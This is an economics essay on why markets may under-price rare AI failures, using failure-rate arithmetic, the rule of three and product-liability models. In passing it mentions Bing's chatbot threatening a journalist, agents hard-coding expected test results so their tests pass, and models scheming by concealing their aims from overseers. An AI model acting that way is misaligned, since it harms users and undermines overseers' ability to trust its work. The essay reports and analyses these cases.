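# Why markets may under-price rare AI failures

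## The market argument and the arithmetic of rare failures

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models sell access to them through subscriptions to chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and contracts with firms that build the models into their own software. The AI companies compete, and their customers can leave. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring. They argue that an AI that ignores instructions, misleads its users or embarrasses the firm that pays for it is a bad product, so a company that wants revenue has to fix those faults. They therefore expect the profit motive to fund much of the work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend.

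The market argument is good for faults that customers run into every week, but much weaker for a fault that occurs once in a million uses. A single customer will probably never see such a fault, even though it happens thousands of times a week in a product with a billion users.

This section uses the following terms. The *developer* is the company that trains a model and sells access to it. A *buyer* is a person or firm that pays for the product. A *user* is a person who uses the product, and may not be the buyer. Employees use what their employer bought, and many people use free versions. A *third party* is someone harmed by a product that they neither bought nor used. An *interaction* is one request to an AI system, together with the response.

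### Why safety should sell

*If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Belfield, 2023) states the commercial case plainly. Published just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it argued that safety was the main reason ChatGPT had beaten its rivals. Haydn Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk rather than in the AI industry. OpenAI had spent six months on safety research and testing before the release. It reported that on its own tests GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Other companies had skipped that work and had to withdraw their models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after launch, because it was producing racist and inflammatory statements. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days in November 2022 because it was inventing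 academic papers. ChatGPT stayed online, where it could earn revenue, and passed 100 million users.

These cases show that the market punishes frequent failures. Tay and Galactica went wrong so often that users found the problem within hours or days, without needing a large sample. The 82% improvement is also relative. If GPT-3.5 had complied with one forbidden request in 100, GPT-4 would still comply with about one in 550, which is much better but far from rare.

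In *Want to win the AGI race?*, an essay from the same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the bolder claim that a company racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do) should invest heavily in alignment for selfish reasons. Alignment, he argued, could well be the "binding constraint" on using such a system. This argument doesn't require a belief in human extinction. He thought that a developer that could not reliably stop a future GPT-7 from breaking the law would not get to deploy it across the economy. Even if safety turned out to block deployment in only half of possible futures, he added, a convincing solution would still be enormously valuable to whoever had it.

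Aschenbrenner expected not only buyers but also journalists, employees, company boards, regulators and the national security establishment to make deployment impossible without good evidence of safety. He thought the public reaction would probably be intense and badly run, like the covid lockdowns. Including these other groups makes his argument harder to refute than one based only on consumer choice. But if he is right, institutions outside the market would deserve much of the credit for safety.

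Even critics of the industry accept that there is unmet demand for reliability. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published on openparliament.ca that distrust is the primary barrier to wider adoption of AI, because people do not feel they can rely on it. He proposed that developers build tools for specific purposes and test them for those purposes, which he thought would bring a large economic gain. If he is right, developers could profit from doing this, which raises the question of why they have not.

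Contributors to AI discussion forums have strengthened the demand side of the argument by pointing out that, in many jobs, most of the economic value appears only once reliability is very high. A car that drives itself safely on 99 trips out of 100 still needs a person at the wheel, so its owner saves almost no labour. Likewise, engineers have to design around a software component that fails now and then, which they don't have to do for one that almost never fails. A developer seeking revenue therefore has reason to keep reducing failures well after its demonstrations look impressive. This is probably the strongest point in favour of the market argument, because it explains why competition would reduce at least some uncommon failures.

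Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC, in remarks reported by TechSpot, that asking how to make advanced AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before it had been invented. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he attributed this to decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and said he expected AI to follow the same path. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind aviation safety.

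The editors' note is about the losses incurred while learning from failures. A second difficulty with the comparison is that the learning may not happen at all. When an airliner crashes, even if only once in a million flights, the airline and the manufacturer know, investigators collect the wreckage, and everyone recognizes the crash as a failure. Jet engines got safer in a system where the people able to fix serious failures learned of nearly all of them. An AI system can give a harmful answer to one person in a private conversation, and that person may leave satisfied, unaware that anything went wrong.

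### The problems that buyers meet

When Aschenbrenner's essay appeared on a discussion forum, a commenter agreed with much of it but divided safety problems into two kinds. Developers have to solve some of them to sell anything, so commercial pressure will get those solved, but nobody has a market incentive to work on problems that never get in the way of a sale. The commenter wrote that commercial pressure pushes developers to make their systems *appear* to do what users want. For a weak system, the appearance is close to the reality because users can check most of what they get. The two differ when a system behaves well in every situation that users try but badly in some that they don't.

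In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of messages in a conversation, and the chatbot stopped answering questions about itself. Belfield rightly cites the episode as a case of unsafe AI hurting its maker, but he also says the reason for the behaviour was unclear. Bad publicity got Microsoft to stop the visible behaviour quickly, which takes much less work than explaining it.

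A defender of Aschenbrenner can answer, as another commenter did, that he was never relying on consumers alone, since governments and industry standards could require tests that a product could not pass on surface polish alone. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes the point about buyers and depends on regulators being able to detect what buyers miss. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that supervision fails once models produce work too complicated for people to check: "If you can't detect bad behavior, you can't prevent it." He was writing about developers, but the point applies at least as well to a customer with a monthly subscription.

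The same disagreement has come back now that developers sell agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In *ceselder's shortform*, a forum thread, one commenter claims that alignment is probably the biggest bottleneck on selling agents. No company wants its product to leak a user's personal data, or to write code that passes its tests only because the expected results are hard-coded. The reply in the thread is that this is partly true, but some essential research has no obvious payoff in sales, such as work on reading a model's internal computations or on preventing scheming, where a model conceals its aims from the people overseeing it. Money spent on such research could also have gone into making the product more engaging.

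Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) argue in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that because alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety, governments and others acting in the public interest should identify and support the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. This advice makes sense only if commercial value and safety value can diverge. *AI safety needs startups*, a forum post in favour of for-profit safety companies, says more bluntly that "Markets are terrible at pricing safety". Its case for such companies rests on their resources, feedback loops and distribution channels.

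Nearly everyone agrees that buyers want safe products, so the dispute is more about which failures buyers ever experience. That depends a lot on how often a failure occurs, which can be calculated.

### One failure in a million

The *failure rate* of an AI system is the share of interactions in which it behaves in a specified harmful way. Each behaviour has its own rate. A chatbot might invent a citation in one answer out of 50 and encourage a dangerous act in one out of a million. *Average-case reliability* is how well the system does on typical interactions. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure this, and so does a buyer who tries a product for a week. A *tail failure* is a harmful behaviour so rare that ordinary use or testing is unlikely to reveal it. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 typical questions has about a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure that happens once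 in a million interactions.

Suppose an assistant fails harmfully in one in a million interactions, and each user has 20 interactions a week. Both numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If every interaction carries the same risk, the chance of meeting the failure at least once in *n* interactions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. A user has 1,040 interactions a year, so the chance over a year is about 0.1%. On average, a user would wait roughly 960 years to see the failure.

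OpenAI's figure for September 2026 was 1.2 billion weekly users, which is consistent with BNN Bloomberg's late-July report, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 20 interactions each, these users together have 24 billion interactions a week, and the failure occurs about 24,000 times. That is one failure every 25 seconds, or around 1.25 million a year.

The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

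| Failure rate | Chance that a given user meets it within a year | Occurrences a week among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 240 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 65% | 24 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 2.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 240 |

Competition should work well for the failure rates in the first two rows. Most users meet those failures within a year, and a rival can advertise that it avoids them. At the rate in the fourth row, 999 users out of 1,000 go through the year without an incident and cannot tell the product from one that never fails. This limits the forum argument about thresholds, because buyers will pay for more reliability only until failures are rare enough to stop bothering them. That point depends on how much each buyer uses the product, while the number of people harmed depends on total use. A large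 firm would have more failures than a single user but fewer than all users combined. With 10,000 employees, each having 20 interactions a week, it would have about ten of the one-in-a-million failures a year, though its employees might not recognise them.

The assumption of 20 messages per user a week looks a little low, though the available figures don't change the order of magnitude of the result. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million weekly users for mid-2025, or about 25 messages per user a week. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report that cites CNBC, gives OpenAI's own August 2025 figures of more than 3 billion messages a day and about 700 million users, or about 30 per user a week. At those rates, 1.2 billion users would produce 30,000 or 36,000 failures a week. More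 recent figures are partial, but they suggest growth. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's estimate that people generate around 4 billion images a week with its products, so a one-in-a-million fault in images alone would occur 4,000 times a week.

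The frequency of a failure doesn't measure its severity. *Expected harm* accounts for both by multiplying the probability of a failure by the loss it causes. Consider two faults, with invented losses. The first happens once in 1,000 interactions and wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time. The second happens once in a million and costs $1,000. Both have an expected harm of a tenth of a cent per interaction, or about $1.04 per user a year and $1.25 billion a year across all users. A buyer who knew both failure rates would pay the same to eliminate either fault. But a typical user encounters the first about once a year and complains about it, and hears of the second, if at all, as something that happened to somebody else. Buyers can't use their own experience to judge the risk of failures so severe that a single one would be a catastrophe.

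Rarity alone would not defeat the market argument. If buyers had accurate information, a dollar a year from each of 1.2 billion people would give a developer ample reason to fix the second fault. But the harm has to reduce the developer's income, and for any one of the 24,000 weekly failures, that depends on whether the buyer notices the failure, judges it correctly, bears the harm, and has a way to make the developer lose money over it.

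Users have trouble noticing a failure that looks like an ordinary answer, and they have trouble judging answers about subjects they don't know. About one in ten ChatGPT messages involves tutoring, according to United Nations University, and students are badly placed to check what they are being taught. Even a user who spots an error has to decide whether it was a one-off or a sign of something wrong with the product, and a single incident is little evidence either way.

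The harm may also fall on people who aren't customers. When Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run a copy), Belfield expected people on the message board 4chan to mass-produce disinformation with it. The targets would be third parties rather than buyers. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study that finds the same problem among developers. A catastrophe hurts the firm that causes it, but it also hurts rivals, whether or not they were careful, so each firm has an incentive to cut corners. Even a user who notices a failure, understands it and suffers from it still needs some way to put pressure on the developer. The 700 million weekly users that Reporter.gr counts include people on the free version, who have no subscription to cancel.

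## What a single buyer can learn from experience

A buyer who has used an assistant for a year without trouble has learned something about it, though how much depends on the number of interactions. A year of use teaches them very little about rare failures.

### The rule of three

For a product with failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean interactions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be unlikely, so a buyer who has had one can rule out large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The boundary is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so after *n* interactions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is known as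 the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, among their patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication may still have a complication rate of 1 in 100.

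After a year of 1,040 interactions without a failure, a household can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 350. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 failure-free interactions, which would take nearly 290 years. To show that it is below 1 in a million, it would need 3 million, which would take about 2,900 years. Developers replace their models every few months, so the household's evidence about one version goes out of date long before it could show either.

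Now suppose that one assistant fails once in 100,000 interactions and its rival once in a million. Over a year, 99% of households using the worse product see no failure, compared with 99.9% of those using the better one. If a household initially thought it equally likely that it had bought either product, a year without failures should make it only 50.2% confident that it has the better one. It can barely tell the two apart, although one does ten times as much harm. About one in 100 households using the worse product does see a failure within the year, but that experience is misleading too, because one failure in a year's 1,040 interactions is about a hundred times the true rate.

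### Firms with enough traffic

A firm that makes a million calls a day to a model from its own software can learn much faster. It reaches 3 million calls in three days. Within a week it should see about 70 failures from the worse of the two products and about seven from the better one, which is plenty to choose between them. A firm whose 10,000 employees each have 20 interactions a week needs 15 weeks to reach 3 million interactions. Developers are keen to keep customers of this size, so the market argument is stronger for these firms than for households.

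But a firm learns only from the failures it can recognise. If it recognises a share *d* of them, a clean record bounds *d* × *p* rather than *p*, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*dn*). A firm that recognises one failure in 100 needs 300 days instead of three for the same bound. If it can't recognise any failures, no amount of traffic will bound the failure rate.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a more sophisticated method to tell a developer when it has tested enough. They bound the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure that nobody has yet seen, much as a naturalist who has recorded some animals might estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Their bound remains valid however often the tester checks it, whereas an ordinary confidence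 bound loses its guarantee if the tester keeps looking and stops at a favourable moment. This method also requires the tester to have a way to decide whether a given output is a failure.

That is hard for the firms with the most traffic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a programmer reviews a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, while a customer-service chatbot's output is usually final. A firm whose chatbot produces a million responses a day can't have people read them all. It can have a second AI model check them, but if that model wrongly flags one good response in 1,000, the firm gets about 1,000 false alarms for each genuine one-in-a-million failure. Li and colleagues extend their method to cheap, imperfect checkers, but the tester still has to pay for some reliable judgements.

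The traffic also has to resemble the use the firm cares about. A firm whose model has processed three million invoices without error has learned very little about how the same model would answer a distressed teenager.

For agents, the risk also depends on how many attempts they get and what happens when one fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, an agent has failed all ten trials of each step in a four-step task, and the tester wants 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports that conclusion for at least 169 attempts at individual steps, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no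 better in real use than it did from the tester's prepared starting points, which the trials cannot check.

### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose an assistant tells a buyer, fluently but wrongly, that they cannot claim a tax relief. The buyer doesn't claim it, nobody corrects the mistake, and the buyer remembers the exchange as helpful. The buyer never counts faults like this against the assistant, even after the harm is done.

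Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested how visible such errors are in the small language model that Apple opens to app developers on its devices. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier to separate right from wrong using 15 features that a user can see, such as length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the same question several times and withholding the answer when the responses disagreed worked far better, cutting confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%, but it required extra computation and led to more refusals. Repeated questioning can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

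The Apple model is small and was often wrong, so these rates don't apply to the leading chatbots. The features also leave out users' knowledge of the subject, which is how people catch most mistakes. Still, the result shows that this model's wrong answers don't look different from its right ones.

More capable models may be harder to catch when they are wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether an answer's explanation helps a reader judge if the answer is correct. Across seven models, the explanations from the most accurate tended to help among the least, and the gap came mainly from wrong answers. The researchers also followed one model through its training on grade-school maths problems. Before developers tuned it on people's preferences between responses, its explanations led raters to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had initially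 accepted. After that tuning, raters caught 60%. Most of the raters were other AI models. A check with 19 undergraduates found only moderate agreement with the AI raters, so the finding is tentative for human readers. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants judged AI answers using either source documents, extracts from them or an explanation by a language model. Those given explanations worked faster, but they were worse at detecting errors and had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

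Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time. Survey answers probably overstate how much people check, and "some of the time" could mean one answer in 20. A user who properly checks one answer in ten, and would not otherwise notice a failure, can learn about failures from two interactions a week instead of 20.

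Checking may also decline as products improve. A blog post, *The valley of medium reliability*, argues that the most dangerous systems are the ones just reliable enough to make people complacent. People ignored the worst suggestions of early satellite navigators, then trusted them blindly once they became fairly good. Residents of places that could flood, but haven't yet, go without insurance. The post offers examples rather than data, but its argument fits the arithmetic above. Each month without a failure gives a household a reason to check less, even though it provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

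### Reviews, benchmarks and experts

Pooling experience ought to help. About 2,900 households with 20 interactions a week produce 3 million interactions in a year, so a consumer panel of that size could test for a one-in-a-million failure. Its members would have to recognise every failure and submit reports even for weeks when nothing went wrong.

Unlike that panel, online reviews come from people who post when something strikes them, and hardly anyone posts about an uneventful week. A reader can count the complaints but not the interactions, so ten horror stories might come from a thousand conversations or from a billion. The data behind *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about the product, include about 137,000 posts from 89,346 people, most of whom posted once. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending that many messages every five seconds. The number of posts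 also did not rise with the number of subscribers, so complaints might not increase even if failures do. A buyer can learn from reviews that a failure exists, but not whether one product has it ten times as often as another.

Benchmarks do have a denominator, but most report average accuracy from a single run. For the past two years, researchers have tried to measure reliability separately. One approach is to repeat each task. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines, uses pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each attempt has only a 59% chance of five successes in a row. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that such repetition is expensive. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) recommends it for old benchmarks where accuracy has stopped rising,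 because two agents with the same average accuracy can differ a lot in consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. Accuracy rose substantially across these releases, but the combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. Safety improved more, with the newest models breaking far fewer of the rules on matters such as checking a customer's identity or charging the right amount. The researchers kept safety out of their combined score because an average can hide a rare disaster, such as when an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. That failure rate is 10,000 times higher than one in a million.

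Errors in benchmarks limit what they can measure. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from 15 popular benchmarks and found that wrong answer keys had hidden real failures. Leading models of the time still got some primary-school maths problems wrong. If 1% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that fails one time in 1,000 is hard to tell from one that never fails. The problem was worse in τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

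Expert buyers are better at recognising failures. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing faults in 31%. Many ordinary readers would have missed these. But it took an international project to assess 3,000 answers, and that is too few to measure rare failures.

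The table applies the rule of three to these samples, under the generous assumptions that observers recognise every failure and that repeated runs of one task are independent.

| Sample | Interactions or runs | Failure rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, τ-bench, per model | 130 | above 1 in 43 |
| Rabanser and colleagues, general-assistant tasks, per model | 825 | above 1 in 275 |
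| One household, one year | 1,040 | above 1 in 350 |
| EBU, four products together | about 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| Firm with 10,000 employees, one year | 10.4 million | above 1 in 3.5 million |
| Firm with a million calls a day, one year | 365 million | above 1 in 120 million |

Testers can do better than the rule of three if they have more information than a count of passes and failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a particular harmful behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. The largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, so they can forecast what will happen across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. But the tester has to specify the behaviour in advance and measure very small probabilities, which a customer who sees only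 the model's answers cannot do. The method therefore suits developers, who can also search the pooled traffic of all their users.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) offers rare evidence on how users respond when a developer fixes a tail failure. It describes safety summaries, short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation into a later one. For example, someone might hint at suicide on Monday and on Thursday ask a question that looks harmless by itself. In internal tests that imitated such cases on ChatGPT's default model at the time, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after. When it compared responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats, it found "no meaningful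 user preference".

One reading is that buyers do not reward the improvement. The arithmetic predicts this, because everyday chats hardly ever contain the situation that the summaries are for. The two products differed only in that situation, so a customer choosing between them on ordinary use would have no reason to pay more for the safer one.

The result can also be read as showing that the improvement does not make the product less appealing. OpenAI was testing for this, since safety measures can make a product worse. Pandey and colleagues found that the Apple model refused 18% of harmless requests for summaries, while three comparable models refused none, and users notice a fault like that within a day. OpenAI seems to have avoided this problem, but it ran the test itself and did not say how many people took part, so the test could have missed a small preference in either direction.

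The result is compatible with both readings. A developer that wants to make this change for another reason, such as fear of lawsuits or concern for its users, can do so without losing sales. But it has to pay for the research, the clinical advisers and the computing, and everyday users' preferences do not bring in extra sales to cover the cost.

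## How a market prices a risk that buyers misjudge

A household learns very little about rare failures from experience, but it still has to decide what an assistant is worth, which depends on how risky it believes the assistant is. *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure, and Producer Liability*, a 1977 paper by the economist Michael Spence, models what happens when such beliefs are wrong. The model is simple enough to work through with numbers.

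### Spence's model

Miceli, Segerson and Wang (2013) give a compact model in *Products Liability When Consumers Vary in Their Susceptibility to Harm*. A firm spends *x* on safety for each unit it sells. For an AI developer, a unit can be one interaction. The probability of failure, π(*x*), falls as *x* rises, but each extra cent reduces it by less. A failure costs the buyer *h*. The buyer's *perceived risk*, the failure probability they believe in when deciding what to pay, is λπ(*x*). A λ of 1 means the buyer's belief is correct, while a λ of 0.01 means they think failures are 100 times rarer than they are.

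Safety spending and failures together cost *x* + π(*x*)*h* per interaction. But competing firms win customers by offering what looks cheapest to the buyer, so they minimise *x* + λπ(*x*)*h*. Geistfeld's (1997) survey, *Products Liability*, explains that a seller therefore invests in safety until the last dollar spent reduces the buyer's estimate of expected injury costs by one dollar.

Suppose that π(*x*) = *k*/*x*, so doubling the spending halves the failure rate. Let *k* be 0.00000001, with *x* in dollars, and let the cost of each failure, *h*, be $10,000. These numbers are illustrative. The developer then minimises *x* + λ*kh*/*x* by spending *x* = √(λ*kh*).

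When buyers perceive the risk accurately, the developer spends 1 cent per interaction and the failure rate is one in a million. Expected harm is also 1 cent, so the total is 2 cents. When buyers perceive only 1% of the risk (λ = 0.01), the developer spends 0.1 cent and the failure rate is one in 100,000. Expected harm rises to 10 cents, so the total is about 10 cents, but buyers think it is 0.2 cents.

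Over a year of 1,040 interactions, the misinformed buyer saves $9.36 on the price but suffers an extra $93.60 in expected harm. A more careful rival can't easily win this buyer over, because its safer product appears to them to cost 1.01 cents per interaction, about five times as much as the dangerous one.

| λ | Developer's safety spending per interaction | Failure rate | Spending plus expected harm |
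|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 cent | 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 cents |
| 0.25 | 0.5 cent | 1 in 500,000 | 2.5 cents |
| 1 | 1 cent | 1 in a million | 2 cents |
| 4 | 2 cents | 1 in 2 million | 2.5 cents |
| 100 | 10 cents | 1 in 10 million | 10.1 cents |

In this example, buyers who overestimate or underestimate the risk by a factor of four raise the total cost by only a quarter. The market argument therefore holds even if buyers are poorly informed, as long as they aren't wildly wrong. But buyers can easily be wildly wrong about a failure that only one user in 1,000 encounters in a year.

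Buyers who underestimate a risk also use the product too much. Suppose an interaction is worth 5 cents more to a buyer than its other costs. The buyer will go ahead if safety spending and expected harm seem to total 0.2 cents, even if they actually total 10.1 cents.

Miceli and colleagues assume that buyers can observe *x* when they buy, an assumption that favours the market. But a household can barely tell the safer product in the example from the dangerous one by using them. If buyers can't tell products apart, they won't pay extra for the safer one, even if they know exactly how often AI products fail on average. As Geistfeld notes, sellers then have no incentive to supply it. He compares this to the "lemons problem" in used cars, where good cars can't fetch a good price because buyers can't recognise them.

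### Making the developer pay

Under strict liability, a seller pays for the harm its product does to buyers, whether or not the seller was careless. The developer in the example would then face the full cost, *x* + π(*x*)*h*, and spend 1 cent per interaction on safety whatever its buyers believed. The price would include that cent and another for expected compensation. Buyers would no longer need to know anything about the risk, because the cheapest product would also have the best balance of safety and cost.

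If buyers already perceive the risk accurately, liability changes nothing in this simple model. They will pay up to 1 cent less for a product that exposes them to 1 cent of expected harm, so the developer loses the money either through a lower price or through damages. When legal costs are included, liability leaves these buyers worse off. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that each dollar that victims of product accidents receive through the legal system costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

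Suppose each $10,000 payment in the example requires another $10,000 in legal costs, and the developer bears both. The developer would spend 1.4 cents per interaction on safety, and the total cost would be 2.8 cents. That is much lower than the 10.1 cents when λ is 0.01, but higher than the 2.5 cents when λ is 0.25. Judged by this cost alone, strict liability is worthwhile here only if buyers underestimate the risk by a factor of about six or more.

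Polinsky and Shavell doubt that buyers of widely sold products are so badly misled, because problems with such products commonly attract the attention of consumers and regulators. They also cite studies of several widely sold products that found no measurable gain in safety from liability. ChatGPT is widely sold, but its failures can attract attention only if somebody recognises them, and their argument best fits products whose accidents are obvious.

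Unrecognised failures weaken liability too. If only one victim in 100 realises what happened and claims, then with λ at 0.01 the developer would spend 0.14 cents per interaction and the failure rate would be about one in 140,000, hardly better than with no liability. In theory, courts could correct for this by awarding each successful claimant 100 times their loss. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, accepts that economic models give punitive damages this role when harm often escapes detection, but he finds that actual awards bear little relation to it. Liability also depends on the developer being able to pay, which the standard model assumes.

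### Monopoly and liability

Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, show that in the idealised model a monopolist chooses the same level of safety as a competitive firm. If the firm saved a cent per product by cutting worthwhile safety, informed buyers would pay over a cent less, so the monopolist earns more by selling a safe product at a high price. In this model, good safety depends on buyers' information, and more competition does not make products safer.

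Market power affects which liability rule is best. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1982) compared strict liability with negligence, under which a firm pays only if it fell short of a required standard of care. When buyers underestimate the risk and firms have no market power, strict liability leads to the right levels of safety and output. If firms have enough market power, negligence is better, and if they have even more, no liability may be best.

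A monopolist sells too little, while buyers who underestimate a risk buy too much, so the two errors partly cancel. Suppose the value of an interaction to different people is spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents, and safety is the only cost of production. Everyone who values an interaction at more than 2 cents should have it. Under strict liability, a monopolist would charge 6 cents. Under negligence, with a required standard of 1 cent of safety spending, it would meet the standard and charge about 5.5 cents, so a few more people would buy, while the failure rate would be the same under both rules.

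Abolishing liability would increase sales further but reduce safety. With λ at 0.01, each interaction would then cost 10.1 cents, more than it was worth to anyone. Polinsky and Rogerson's result is about the combined value of safety and output, so it gives no reason to expect fewer failures from a developer that faces no liability.

### Harm to people outside the sale

In all these calculations, the harm falls on the buyer. If an assistant helps its user to defraud a stranger, the buyer's own loss from the failure is zero. Spending on safety would then raise the price without reducing the buyer's loss, so the cheapest product is the one whose developer spends nothing on that risk. Better information wouldn't help, because zero multiplied by any value of λ is still zero. Polinsky and Shavell, who are sceptical of liability to customers, accept that the case for liability to strangers is stronger,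 since market forces don't penalise firms for harming people who aren't their customers.

Some failures harm both the user and a stranger. If each failure in the example cost each of them $10,000, accurately informed buyers would still pay for 1 cent of safety, but the right amount would be 1.4 cents. The stranger would get most of the protection for free, because what buyers spend to protect themselves also protects the stranger.

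The price can also reflect harm to third parties when the user is legally liable for it. Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, discuss products such as a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. If the owner has to compensate the neighbour and can afford to, they will want a safer mower. In the AI example, a user who is liable for $10,000 but has only $1,000 would pay for 0.32 cents of safety, and the failure rate would be about one in 316,000. Hay and Spier propose that the manufacturer pay the shortfall, here $9,000, which would bring safety spending back to 1 cent.

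Their remedy raises the price for everyone, so too many careful users leave if they are more sensitive to price than harmful users are. It also depends on users knowing that they may have to pay.

Insurance can similarly shield buyers from the financial cost of harm. Geistfeld points out that health insurers ordinarily don't set premiums according to the products people buy. A perfectly informed buyer with complete cover would then have no financial reason to pay for a safer product.

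### Buyers who fear too much

The example with λ at 0.01 assumes that buyers underestimate rare failures, but Viscusi's *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* reports that people tend to overestimate small risks, such as death by lightning, and to overreact to publicity. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the 1980s, sales of the painkiller temporarily collapsed, although the risk to any one buyer nationally was small. Survey respondents put the chance of lung cancer from smoking at 42 in 100, four to eight times the scientific estimate. If buyers overestimated the risk of an AI failure by the same factor, with λ between 4 and 8, the developer in the example would spend between two and three times the right amount.

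These cases are good evidence that people don't always ignore small probabilities, but they concern risks that people have heard about. Viscusi says that people generally act as if the probability of a hazard they don't suspect were zero. Geistfeld describes a similar dispute between two legal scholars. Alan Schwartz concluded from psychological studies that consumers tend to overestimate product risks, and Howard Latin concluded that they usually underestimate them. Both agreed that people overestimate the risks they notice, but Latin argued that people never notice most product risks because they have so many uneventful experiences with the product. Geistfeld finds Latin's argument persuasive, and it fits an AI assistant that has already given thousands of successful answers.

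Different failures of the same product can therefore have very different values of λ. Suppose a developer faces two faults, each with the costs in the example. One has been in the news, and buyers overestimate it by a factor of four. Nobody has heard of the other, and its λ is 0.01. The developer spends 2 cents on the first and 0.1 cent on the second. This total of 2.1 cents is slightly more than the 2 cents it ought to spend on the pair, so the market would seem to be working well to someone who looked only at the safety budget. But the two faults together cost 12.6 cents per interaction instead of 4.

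### Warranties and advertising

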